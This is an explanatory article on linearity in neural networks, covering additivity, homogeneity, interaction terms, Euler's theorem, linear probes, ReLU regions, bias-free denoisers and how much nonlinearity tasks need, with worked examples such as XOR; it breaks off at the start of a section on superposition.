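# Linearity in neural networks: additivity, homogeneity and where networks depart from them

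## Linear maps and why they make a network readable

A linear map is a function that preserves addition and scaling. Adding two inputs and then applying the map gives the same result as applying it to each and adding the outputs, and doubling an input doubles the output. A neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of learned weights, which is a linear map, then passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over many layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes "the vast majority of the computation", counted in arithmetic operations, to the linear maps.

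The small nonlinear share lets a network compute functions that no matrix can, but it also makes networks hard to explain. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, mostly use methods suited to the linear share. They split outputs into contributions, look for directions that represent concepts, and add vectors to change what a model does. How reliable the results are depends on where and how much a network departs from linearity.

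### Additivity and homogeneity

A function f from vectors to vectors is additive if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all inputs x and y. It is homogeneous of degree k if f(cx) = cᵏ f(x) for all inputs x and every number c. A linear map, or linear operator, is additive and homogeneous of degree 1. In finite dimensions, every linear map can be written as multiplication by a matrix.

The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 3), which are its two columns. It sends their sum (1, 1) to (3, 3), the sum of the two outputs. Multiplying that input by 4 multiplies the output by 4, so (4, 4) goes to (12, 12). The columns determine every other output too, since the output for any (x₁, x₂) is x₁ times the first column plus x₂ times the second.

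Most layers that programmers call linear also add a constant vector b, the bias, which makes them affine maps, Wx + b. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) mention in a footnote to *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* that deep learning convention ignores the difference. However, a nonzero bias breaks both additivity and homogeneity. With b = (1, −1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) go to (3, −1) and (2, 2), which add up to (5, 1), but their sum (1, 1) goes to (4, 2). The two results differ by b because adding the outputs counts the bias twice. Homogeneity fails because (2, 2) goes to (7, 5), while twice the output for (1, 1) is (8, 4).

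The change in output still depends linearly on the change in input, though. Since f(x + u) − f(x) = Wu, moving the input by (0, 1) moves the output by (1, 3) from any starting point. Biases are therefore easy to handle. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) leaves them out of its equations because a model can simulate a bias with ordinary weights and one extra dimension that always equals one.

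A bilinear map takes two inputs and is linear in each while the other stays fixed. Multiplication is the simplest case. Doubling one factor of 3 × 5 doubles the product to 30, and doubling both quadruples it to 60, so the product is homogeneous of degree 2 as a function of the pair. It is not additive, because the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have product 0 but their sum, (1, 1), has product 1.

### Why every nonlinear part fails additivity

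Additivity nearly implies homogeneity. If f is additive, then f(2x) = f(x + x) = 2f(x), and in the same way f(nx) = n f(x) for any whole number n. Putting x/n in place of x gives f(x/n) = f(x)/n, so scaling x by any fraction scales f(x) by the same fraction. Negative numbers follow from f(x) + f(−x) = f(0) = 0. If f is also continuous, the same holds for every real number, because every real number is a limit of fractions. Some additive functions are not linear, but they are discontinuous at every point. The usual building blocks of a network are continuous, so any that are not linear must break additivity.

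Homogeneity does not imply additivity. The cube root of x₁³ + x₂³ is homogeneous of degree 1 for every c, but it equals 1 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1) and about 1.26 at (1, 1), where additivity would require 2. Networks more often have positive homogeneity, which requires the scaling rule only for c > 0. ReLU, the function max(0, t) that many networks apply to each number in a layer, is positively homogeneous of degree 1. Tripling an input of 2 triples the output, but changing the input to −2 gives 0 instead of −2. ReLU is also not additive for inputs of opposite sign, since ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) is 2 but ReLU(2 − 1) is 1.

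*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) derives F(αx) = αF(x), for α ≥ 0, for whole networks that combine matrix multiplications, pooling and ReLU-like activations and have no biases. Doubling the contrast of an image then doubles every class score and does not change their ranking. Removing the biases reduced accuracy only marginally in the paper's experiments, but such a network always outputs zero for an all-zero input, which makes it unsuitable for some tasks. A useful network can thus obey the scaling rule for every positive factor and be nonlinear only because it is not additive.

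### The interaction term

A direct test for failures of additivity compares two changes made together with the same two changes made separately. For an input x and changes u and v, the interaction term is

f(x + u + v) − f(x + u) − f(x + v) + f(x).

The interaction term is zero for every affine map, because the linear parts and the biases both cancel. A continuous function whose interaction term is zero for all x, u and v must also be affine. For the product x₁x₂, with u = (a, 0) and v = (0, b), the term equals ab at every starting point. For ReLU it depends on the starting point: two steps of +1 from −1 give 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while two steps of +1 from 5 give 7 − 6 − 6 + 5 = 0. A single nonzero value therefore proves that a function is not affine, but a zero shows only that there is no interaction for the particular x, u and v tested.

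Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, applied this kind of check to language models in the style of GPT-2. They made small changes to the models' activations, the vectors of numbers that a network holds at a given layer for a given input, and measured the effect on the output. The models responded linearly within a bounded range of sizes, and the authors treat the point where two effects stop adding up as the edge of that range. (They call additivity "superposition", as physicists do. Interpretability researchers use that word for the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions.)

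Interactions also quickly become too numerous to list. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that changes many individual neurons at once, starting from the average difference in each neuron's activation between two sets of texts. Treating each neuron separately ignores interactions that the paper found "can be sizeable", but a thousand changes already make 499,500 pairs, before any triples. Calculating the interactions explicitly is infeasible for thousands of changes, according to the paper, so the method uses an iterative approximation.

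### The Jacobian and Euler's theorem

Near any input, a smooth function f is almost affine. Its Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives at x, with the derivative of output i with respect to input j in row i and column j. When the input changes by a small u, J(x)u is the best linear approximation to the change in output, so f(x + u) ≈ f(x) + J(x)u. The Jacobian varies with x unless f is affine, and for f(x) = Wx + b it is W everywhere.

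Homogeneity ties the Jacobian to the output itself. Differentiating f(cx) = cᵏ f(x) with respect to c, and then setting c = 1, gives Euler's theorem:

J(x)x = k f(x).

The product x₁x₂ has Jacobian (x₂, x₁), and multiplying this by the input gives 2x₁x₂, which matches the theorem for degree 2. *Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019) applies the theorem to deep ReLU networks without biases, where k = 1. Away from the kinks of the ReLUs, the output of such a network equals its Jacobian times its input.

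Biases add a second term. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) treats them as extra inputs, so the output equals the input part J(x)x plus each bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) makes the same split and observes that in a ReLU network the bias part is constant within each region where the network is affine. Other nonlinear functions leave a remainder even without biases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* calls this remainder an implicit bias and reports that in practical networks it is often much larger than the explicit ones.

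An exact formula of this sort can still mislead. The function max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which a ReLU network without biases can compute. At the input (3, 2) its Jacobian is (1, 0), so the formula from Euler's theorem attributes the whole output of 3 to the first input and nothing to the second. Yet setting the first input to zero lowers the output only from 3 to 2. The attributions sum to the correct output, but they describe the matrix J(3, 2), which matches the function only while the first input is at least as large as the second.

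### What linearity gives an analyst

A truly linear map rules out this mismatch. Its output is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ, where wⱼ is column j of the matrix. Each input component j contributes xⱼwⱼ regardless of the other components, and deleting it subtracts exactly that amount from the output. Twenty measurements are enough to determine a linear map with 20 inputs, whereas an arbitrary function might need a separate measurement for each of the more than one million ways to switch those inputs on and off.

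The analyst may also express the input in any basis, meaning any full set of independent directions. For an invertible matrix M, replacing x by Mx and W by WM⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues use this argument to explain why the individual coordinates of a word embedding (the vector that represents a word) deserve no special attention. A function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so the choice of basis is no longer arbitrary and the layer has what they call a privileged basis. The drawback of being free to choose any basis is that the analyst can't tell from a linear map alone which directions mean anything.

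Composing linear maps gives another linear map, so a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single matrix. This is why networks put nonlinear steps between the layers.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. That vector begins the token's residual stream, a running total to which each later block adds its output. Attention blocks carry information between tokens. Each contains several heads, and each head computes weights over the tokens so far, mixes their vectors according to those weights, and adds the result, multiplied by learned matrices, to the stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one token at a time. They multiply its vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU or the smoother GELU, and multiply the result by a second matrix.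 A normalization step, usually before each block, rescales the vector to a standard size. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for each possible next token.

An attention head scores a pair of tokens by xᵢᵀW_QᵀW_K xⱼ, which is bilinear in the two tokens' vectors, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Layer normalization, as Guo and colleagues define it, subtracts the mean of the components from each component and then divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the mean square of the centred components and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is linear, so only the division is nonlinear. The common variant RMSNorm skips the subtraction.

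| Part | Additive? | Homogeneous? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, unembedding and other weight matrices, without bias | Yes | Degree 1 |
| Attention score | In each token's vector separately | Degree 2, if both vectors scale |
| Softmax | No | No |
| Attention head with its weights held fixed | Yes | Degree 1 |
| MLP with ReLU, without biases | No | Degree 1, for c > 0 |
| MLP with GELU | No | No |
| Layer normalization or RMSNorm, with ε = 0 and no added bias | No | Degree 0, for c > 0 |

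The fourth row of the table describes freezing, which means holding an input-dependent factor, such as an attention weight, at its value for one input. The remaining computation is linear, but it matches the network only on inputs where the factor would have that value anyway.

Researchers disagree about whether the residual stream counts as linear. Elhage and colleagues (2021) say it has "a deeply linear structure" because every block reads from it through a matrix and writes to it by addition. Multiplying the output matrix of one block by the input matrix of a later one therefore gives "virtual weights" between the two. For small attention-only models, ignoring normalization, they expand the whole network into a sum of separate paths from input to output. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, objects that the stream is a plain sum of block outputs and is not linear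 in anything more useful. Adding a vector v at one layer changes the input to every later block. Because those blocks apply normalization and the MLP's nonlinear function, the final vector does not shift by v or by any simple function of v. According to the note, even a network without residual connections is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the last layer and zero on the rest.

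The objection seems right about interventions, but it doesn't invalidate the virtual weights. They measure how much of one block's output reaches the input matrix of another, up to the normalization factor. The second block then applies its own function, which is nonlinear for an MLP block.

Researchers have found that the coordinates of the residual stream stand out in trained models, even though the architecture gives them no special role, so the choice of basis is less free in practice than in theory. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* rules out layer normalization and rounding errors as causes. It tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because Adam rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

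### Features as directions

Interpretability researchers call a property of the input a feature if a network represents it and they try to read or change it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a well-known feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge came up, in many languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

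The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues give each feature i a direction dᵢ, so an input with feature strengths z₁, z₂, … produces the activation z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. They add that the features are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input". Recognizing a bridge in a photograph, for example, takes many nonlinear layers. The hypothesis concerns only the last step, from the feature strengths to the activation vector.

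Chris Olah restated the idea in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) because the earlier wording had mixed up the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second claim deeper and divides it into "composition as addition" and "intensity as scaling", which are additivity and homogeneity applied to the map from features to activations. A feature with several dimensions can satisfy both properties.

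The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which all features are directions, and a weak form, in which some are. Tests have found both supporting cases and exceptions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from two in 2022. They argue that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in a counterexample. In their view, a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

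### Linear readout and linear computation

Much of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from probes. A linear probe is an affine function Wᵀa + b that a researcher fits to predict a feature from an activation a. If the prediction is accurate, the feature is linearly readable at that point in the network. This doesn't show that the network computes linearly, though people often infer that it does. Linear computation is a separate claim about the map from one activation to another.

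A probe can read a feature linearly even when the step that computed the feature is nonlinear. Let x₁ and x₂ be 0 or 1, and let a neuron compute f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The neuron outputs 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so a probe with a weight of one reads the feature "both on" perfectly. But the interaction term f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and it would be 0 for any affine map, so no affine map of the two inputs could replace the neuron. Conversely, a linear layer can pass along weekdays arranged in a circle, even though no single direction before or after the layer gives the day.

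Storing features linearly does not guarantee that a linear probe can read them. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, where the activation equals Az for a matrix A and a vector z of feature strengths, from linear accessibility, where each strength is close to the inner product of the activation with some probe vector. When features outnumber dimensions, linear accessibility is the stricter requirement. The direction that stores a feature may also differ from the direction that reads it. Suppose "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" exactly, because its inner product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction. The probe (0, 1) likewise reads "happy" exactly. Using the storage direction (1, 0) as the probe for "cat" would give the sum of the two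 features' strengths.

A readable feature may also have no effect on what the model does next. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction causally inert if changing the activation along it has almost no effect, and calls an inert direction "dead weight" if a probe relies on it heavily. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for both a probe, to show that a feature is present in linear form, and an intervention, to show that later computation uses it. Intervening on one feature doesn't show whether that computation is linear. To test this, a researcher has to change two features separately and then together, and check whether the effects add.

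## Small networks with and without ReLU

### Stacked linear layers

Two affine layers in a row give

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is a single affine layer with matrix W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂. A third layer merges with this one in the same way, and so does every later one. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks the rule on random data, where two linear layers and the merged layer agreed to within 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A difference that small is ordinary rounding error.

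Extra linear layers don't expand the set of functions a linear network can compute, and a narrow layer can shrink it. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs, and a product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors. Suppose a network maps 100 inputs to 5 hidden numbers and then to 100 outputs. The merged matrix has 10,000 entries but a rank of at most 5, so at least 95 independent directions of input have no effect on the output. Widening other layers cannot raise the rank above the width of the narrowest layer.

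### XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Starting from (0, 0) and switching on each input, its interaction term is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

The interaction term of an affine map is always 0, so no affine map computes XOR. The affine map with the smallest squared error is the constant ½, which is wrong by ½ on all four inputs. Applying a threshold to an affine map doesn't compute XOR either. For any affine map f, f(1,1) + f(0,0) equals f(1,0) + f(0,1), so f(1,1) and f(0,0) cannot both lie below a threshold while f(1,0) and f(0,1) lie above it.

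Two ReLUs are enough:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

This solution appears in lecture slides by Kang, in *L2 deep feedforward networks*. Cinar and Gaussier (2017) take the example from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
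| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The second ReLU is the "both on" neuron from the previous section, whose interaction term is 1. Its weight of −2 makes its contribution −2, which is the whole interaction term of XOR. The first ReLU contributes 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, because x₁ + x₂ is never negative on these inputs, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. On binary inputs, x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) therefore computes XOR with only one ReLU.

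*Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) uses the same observation to shrink trained networks. If every hidden layer uses ReLU, all the inputs to the second and later layers are non-negative. If a neuron in one of those layers also has non-negative weights and a non-negative bias, its weighted sum plus bias is never negative. Its ReLU therefore leaves that value unchanged, and the neuron can be merged into the next layer.

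The hidden layer of the XOR network maps both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0). It maps (0, 0) to itself and (1, 1) to (2, 1). In these coordinates XOR is the linear function h₁ − 2h₂, so a linear probe can recover it perfectly from the hidden layer, although no linear probe can recover it from the inputs.

### Linear in the input, nonlinear in the weights

A stack of linear layers computes only a linear map, but it does not train like a single layer. The smallest such network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, giving w₂w₁x. This output is linear in x, but doubling both weights quadruples the output. With L layers and no biases, the output is homogeneous of degree L in the weights. The training loss is also not convex, so the midpoint between two good solutions can be worse than both. For example, if the target product is 1, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit exactly, but their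 midpoint (0, 0) has product 0.

Suppose that training should bring the product a = w₂w₁ to a target s by reducing ½(s − a)² in very small steps. Each weight then changes at a rate equal to the other weight times the remaining error:

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − a), dw₂/dt = w₁(s − a).

If the two weights start out equal, their product follows da/dt = 2a(s − a). A single weight would follow da/dt = s − a, so it would change fastest at the start. For s = 1 and a starting product of 0.001, the two-weight network's product grows at a rate of about 0.002 at first and 0.5 when it is halfway to the target, which is about 250 times faster. Training therefore looks stalled at first and then improves abruptly.

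*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) found such plateaus and rapid transitions in deep linear networks and derived formulas for them. With matrices in place of single weights, the network learns one pattern after another. The patterns come from the singular value decomposition of the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data. This decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of separate input–output pairs, each with its own strength. A review, *Neural networks* (2023), describes deep linear networks as learning these pairs "mode by mode". In the two-weight example, s corresponds to the strength. Starting from 0.001, the product reaches half its target after about 3.5 units of time for s = 1 and 1.0 for s = 4, so the network learns stronger patterns first.

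Theorists use deep linear networks to isolate the effect of depth on training. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) cites earlier work in which depth biased the learned map towards low rank, even when the layers were wide enough to allow a higher rank.

### Rounding as a nonlinearity

Merging linear layers assumes exact arithmetic. In OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), Jakob Foerster showed that a network could exploit the difference between exact and computer arithmetic. The float32 format stores each number in 32 bits, as a fraction and a power of two. Its smallest normal positive number, "min", is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Many computers can store smaller numbers in a special form, but TensorFlow, which the experiment used, turned that form off for most operations. Results smaller than min therefore became zero, an effect called underflow.

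Let a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min and c = 1/min. Adding first gives 0.9 min, which underflows to 0, so (a + b)c = 0. Multiplying first gives ac + bc = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so multiplication by c is not additive. This example assumes that a and b are not themselves rounded to 0 before the multiplication, although both are below min. A second example from OpenAI uses only normal numbers, a = 2.5 min, b = −1.6 min and c = min. Then (a + b) + c is 0 + min = min, while (b + c) + a is 0 + 2.5 min = 2.5 min. The exact sum is 1.9 min.

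The network in the experiment classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its three layers had 668,672 weights, not counting biases, but in exact arithmetic the layers would merge into one matrix with 7,840 weights. The code divided the hidden values by 2¹²⁵, which turns a value of 1 into 2 × min. Values between −0.5 and 0.5 then underflowed to zero, so rounding served as the activation function.

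Standard backpropagation could not use this, because the software calculates derivatives as if the arithmetic were exact. Evolution strategies estimate the gradient by changing the weights at random and measuring the network's actual performance, including the effects of rounding.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with very small activations | over 99% | 96.7% |

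OpenAI attributes the improvement to the nonlinearity. The two versions differ in training method as well as in the size of their activations, but with exact arithmetic both would have been limited to the same set of affine maps. At ordinary magnitudes the nonlinearity is negligible, as the textbook's difference of 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ shows.

### ReLU and its regions

ReLU departs from linearity far more, and at every scale. As the previous section showed, it fails the scaling rule for negative factors and additivity for inputs of opposite sign. How much these failures matter depends on its inputs. If they are all positive, ReLU behaves as a linear function. *From Alexnet to Transformers* (Bouniot, Redko and colleagues, 2023) measures how close an activation function is to affine on the inputs it actually receives. A score of 1 means it is affine on them, and lower scores mean a greater departure.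 The paper reports that average nonlinearity in well-known image-recognition networks tended to decrease until 2020. Vision transformers then reversed the trend and were the most nonlinear of these networks.

Each ReLU works as a gate that either passes its input unchanged or replaces it with zero. For a whole layer, ReLU(z) = Dz, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every open gate and a 0 for every closed one. A network with one hidden layer is then

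f(x) = W₂D(x)(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

As long as the gates stay as they are, D is constant and f is affine. In the XOR network the gates depend only on s = x₁ + x₂:

| Range of s | Open gates | Output | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 to 1 | First | s | (1, 1) |
| Above 1 | Both | 2 − s | (−1, −1) |

These ranges cut the plane into three regions separated by parallel lines. The fourth combination, with only the second gate open, never occurs, because s cannot be above 1 and below 0 at once.

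With more inputs and layers, the regions become polytopes, convex shapes with flat sides, some of which extend to infinity. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, describe how each neuron in the first layer cuts the input space along a flat boundary. Boundaries from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones. A list of open and closed gates, which they call a spline code, identifies each polytope, and crossing one boundary usually changes one entry. A network with M ReLUs has at most 2ᴹ spline codes. Fewer actually occur, but their number still grows exponentially.

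Researchers have often measured a network's complexity by its number of linear regions. Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, showed that this count can be misleading, because neighbouring regions may have almost the same affine map. They instead measured how far a network's output departs from a straight line between two inputs. They trained image classifiers of increasing width on data with 20% noisy labels. The density of regions kept rising with width, whereas the departure from a straight line rose for networks that overfitted the noise and fell again for the largest ones, much as the test error did. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proposes comparing the number of regions a network uses with the minimum needed to approximate the target function.

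### Networks without biases

Without biases, a ReLU network with L layers is a product of matrices applied to the input:

f(x) = W_L D_{L−1} … D₁W₁x.

Away from the boundaries, a small enough change in x leaves the gates unchanged, so this product is also the Jacobian. Hence f(x) = J(x)x exactly, as Euler's theorem implies. Multiplying x by a positive number c changes no signs, so the gates stay the same and J(cx) = J(x). Every region is therefore a cone that extends from the origin. If two inputs are in the same cone, so is their sum, so additivity holds for them. It can fail only for inputs in different cones.

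The XOR network has a bias and lacks these properties. At (1, 1), its Jacobian times the input is −2, and the bias adds 2, so the output is 0.

Image denoising showed early on that the scaling rule is useful. In *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) studied networks that recover a clean image from a noisy one without knowing the noise level σ. In a network with biases, the output for a noisy image y is A_y y + b_y, where A_y is the Jacobian and b_y is the combined effect of the biases. In ordinary denoisers, b_y was small at the noise levels used in training, but at higher levels it grew sharply and performance collapsed.

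Mohan and colleagues removed the additive constants from four denoising network designs and trained each version on natural photographs. The bias-free networks performed about as well as the originals at noise levels within the training range and much better outside it. In one example, both versions were trained on noise only up to σ = 10, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255. At σ = 90, the original failed, while the bias-free network performed at the level of the best denoisers.

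The scaling rule partly explains this. Dividing a photograph with noise of 90 by nine gives a low-contrast photograph with noise of 10, and a bias-free network must treat the two alike, since f(y) = 9f(y/9). But the network still has to handle an unusually faint image. The paper concludes only that biases prevent generalization and that removing them allows it. Removing them did not help the networks handle unfamiliar amounts of blur.

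Because f(y) = A_y y, each row of A_y gives the exact weights with which the network combines noisy pixels into one clean pixel. These weights averaged over smooth areas without crossing edges, and over wider areas when there was more noise. Most singular values of A_y were close to zero, so the network approximately projected the image onto a small subspace. For patches of 1,600 pixels, the effective dimension of this subspace fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ. The remaining noise power is σ² times that dimension, so the error grew in proportion to σ, whereas with a fixed subspace it would grow in proportion to σ².

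A bias-free network is not additive, because the matrix A_y differs between images. Mohan and colleagues call such a network "strictly linear", which is too strong. They acknowledge that their analysis is "very local", because small changes to an image open and close gates, which changes the matrix.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) tested the scaling rule directly on a more recent network. For factors such as ½, 2 and 8, the relative error was exactly zero, since multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent of a floating-point number. For other factors it stayed below 10⁻⁴. Adding a single layer normalization raised the error to about 0.9, because normalization removes the scale of its input. The network had 0.82 million parameters and trained on noise up to about σ = 64, but it still improved images at σ = 200, raising their signal-to-noise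 ratio from 7.4 to 20.0 decibels. Markou did not train a version with biases for comparison, so this result is consistent with the earlier explanation but does not test it again. The network's Jacobian was also far from symmetric, unlike those in the 2019 study, so the description of denoising as a projection may not apply to every bias-free denoiser.

### Polytopes or directions

Since regions can describe a network exactly, they might also be the right units for interpreting it. Black and colleagues argue that directions cannot fully describe how a network uses its nonlinear steps, partly because a network may store more features than it has dimensions. The directions then overlap, and the network needs ReLU to filter out the interference. Directions also don't capture the effect of scale. In a linear network, multiplying a layer's activations by a positive number leaves the predicted class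 unchanged. But when the researchers scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar in the image classifier InceptionV1, its prediction changed to cheetah.

In the XOR network, moving from the origin along the direction (1, 1) raises the output to 1 at (0.5, 0.5), then lowers it to 0 at (1, 1) and −2 at (2, 2). The output starts to fall at the boundary between two polytopes. According to Black and colleagues, the view of features as directions depends on a range within which each direction keeps its meaning, but does not specify that range. They propose using groups of neighbouring polytopes as the units instead of directions. Neighbouring polytopes differ by a single gate, so they usually transform activations in similar ways.

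Their experiments gave this proposal mixed support:

- Most clusters of activations had a single recognizable meaning, in both InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small. Clusters of spline codes did too. But the directions that they found with a standard decomposition method also mostly had one meaning each, even across many polytopes.
- Images of different classes had more boundaries between them, per unit of distance, than images of the same class. The difference was small, grew in later layers and was missing in an untrained network.
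- The prediction that boundaries would mark where a direction changes its meaning was only partly right. Boundaries were densest when the researchers scaled activations down, about halfway to the origin. Many changes of predicted class occurred when they scaled activations up, where there were few boundaries.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that seeing features as directions does not require the network to be linear. In his view, researchers interpret the directions before and after a nonlinear step, and the step maps meaningful directions to new meaningful ones, whereas a linear map could only recombine the old ones. Nanda also pointed out that every ReLU network divides its space into polytopes, even one with random weights, so a description in terms of polytopes can be exact without being a useful explanation.

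Nanda also raised an objection about transformers, which normalize the residual stream before each block reads from it. The rescaling depends on all the features present. It preserves directions but could move an activation into a different polytope, so Nanda argued that training should favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes. The authors found this reasonable but had not studied it. They replied that the two views can coexist, since polytopes whose boundaries all pass through the origin, as in a bias-free network, are in effect sets of directions.

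Nanda's account fits the hidden layer of the XOR network, which makes XOR readable along a direction. But predicting the output of −2 at (2, 2) requires knowing which ReLUs are active. Regions therefore matter most for predicting what a network does at unusual scales. In Black and colleagues' own tests, directions described what a layer represents at least as well as regions did, and there are far fewer of them. Black and colleagues concede that they don't know how to break polytopes down into features that people can understand separately, and they are "not sure" whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

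### How much nonlinearity a task needs

XOR needs only one ReLU, and some larger tasks need hardly more. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and update a hidden state. They applied ReLU to only P of the hidden units and left the others linear. The readout was also linear, so any nonlinear processing of the sequence had to happen in those P units or in the encoder that prepared the inputs.

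Classifying film reviews as positive or negative did not require nonlinearity. Networks with P = 0 and P = 100 did not differ significantly in accuracy, and 98% of the variation in the hidden state lay along one direction, which the network used to accumulate evidence. The task was easy for a linear network partly because its input word vectors already separated words such as "good" and "bad".

In the addition task, a network reads a stream of numbers, two of them marked, and must output the sum of the marked numbers. Brenner and Koppe prove that no linear version can do this. A number v with a mark m (0 or 1) should contribute mv to the answer, so starting from an unmarked zero, the interaction between changing the number to v and switching on the mark is v. An affine network cannot produce this because its interaction term is always 0. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, mv equals ReLU(v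 + m − 1), which is the "both on" neuron again. In their experiments, a single ReLU unit reduced the error by orders of magnitude.

Adding more ReLUs sometimes made performance worse. In a copying task, networks had to repeat eight symbols after a delay of 200 steps. Linear networks did better than chance but never became reliable, networks with one ReLU often recalled the sequence perfectly, and fully nonlinear networks did worst because their training was unstable. Linear networks solved only two of 11 cognitive tasks. With 20 training examples per task, networks with one to eight ReLUs did better than both linear and fully nonlinear ones, but with 500 examples the fully nonlinear networks were best.

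A harder test, SCAN, requires turning commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into sequences of actions. Here a few ReLUs were not enough:

| ReLU units in the encoder (of 128) | ReLU units in the decoder (of 128) | Sequences fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20–30% |
| 32 | 32 | over 99.9% |
| 128 | 128 | about 96% |
| 0 | 64 | up to 99% |
| Any number tested | 0 | below 80% |

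The decoder, which produces the actions, needed the nonlinearity more than the encoder, which reads the command. A single count for the whole network would not show this difference.

Trained language models also contain steps that are close to affine on typical text. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one MLP block at a time with an affine map fitted to the block's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens. He then measured the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, which has a different design, replacing a middle block raised it by as little as 1.9%, but replacing the first block raised it by 513%.

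Although replacing a single MLP block with an affine map did little harm, replacing 12 of the 24 blocks in GPT-2 Medium at once raised perplexity by 246%, and further training only reduced this increase to 72%. Balogh also replaced four middle blocks, trained the model further and obtained a lower perplexity than the original's, which he takes as evidence that the nonlinear blocks were harmful. But the same amount of extra training without any replacement lowered perplexity by 14.8%, compared with 13.5% for the version with four affine blocks, so the improvement seems to come from the extra training. A version that could switch between the affine map and the original block did better than both, lowering perplexity by 17.3%, so some of the nonlinearity in those blocks was still useful.

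## Storing more features than dimensions

ReLU helped networks compute something new from their inputs in the examples so far, but it can also help them recover what they have stored. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. A readout of one feature then picks up part of the others, which is called interference. The harm this causes depends mainly on how many features are active at once and whether the readout is linear.

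### The toy model

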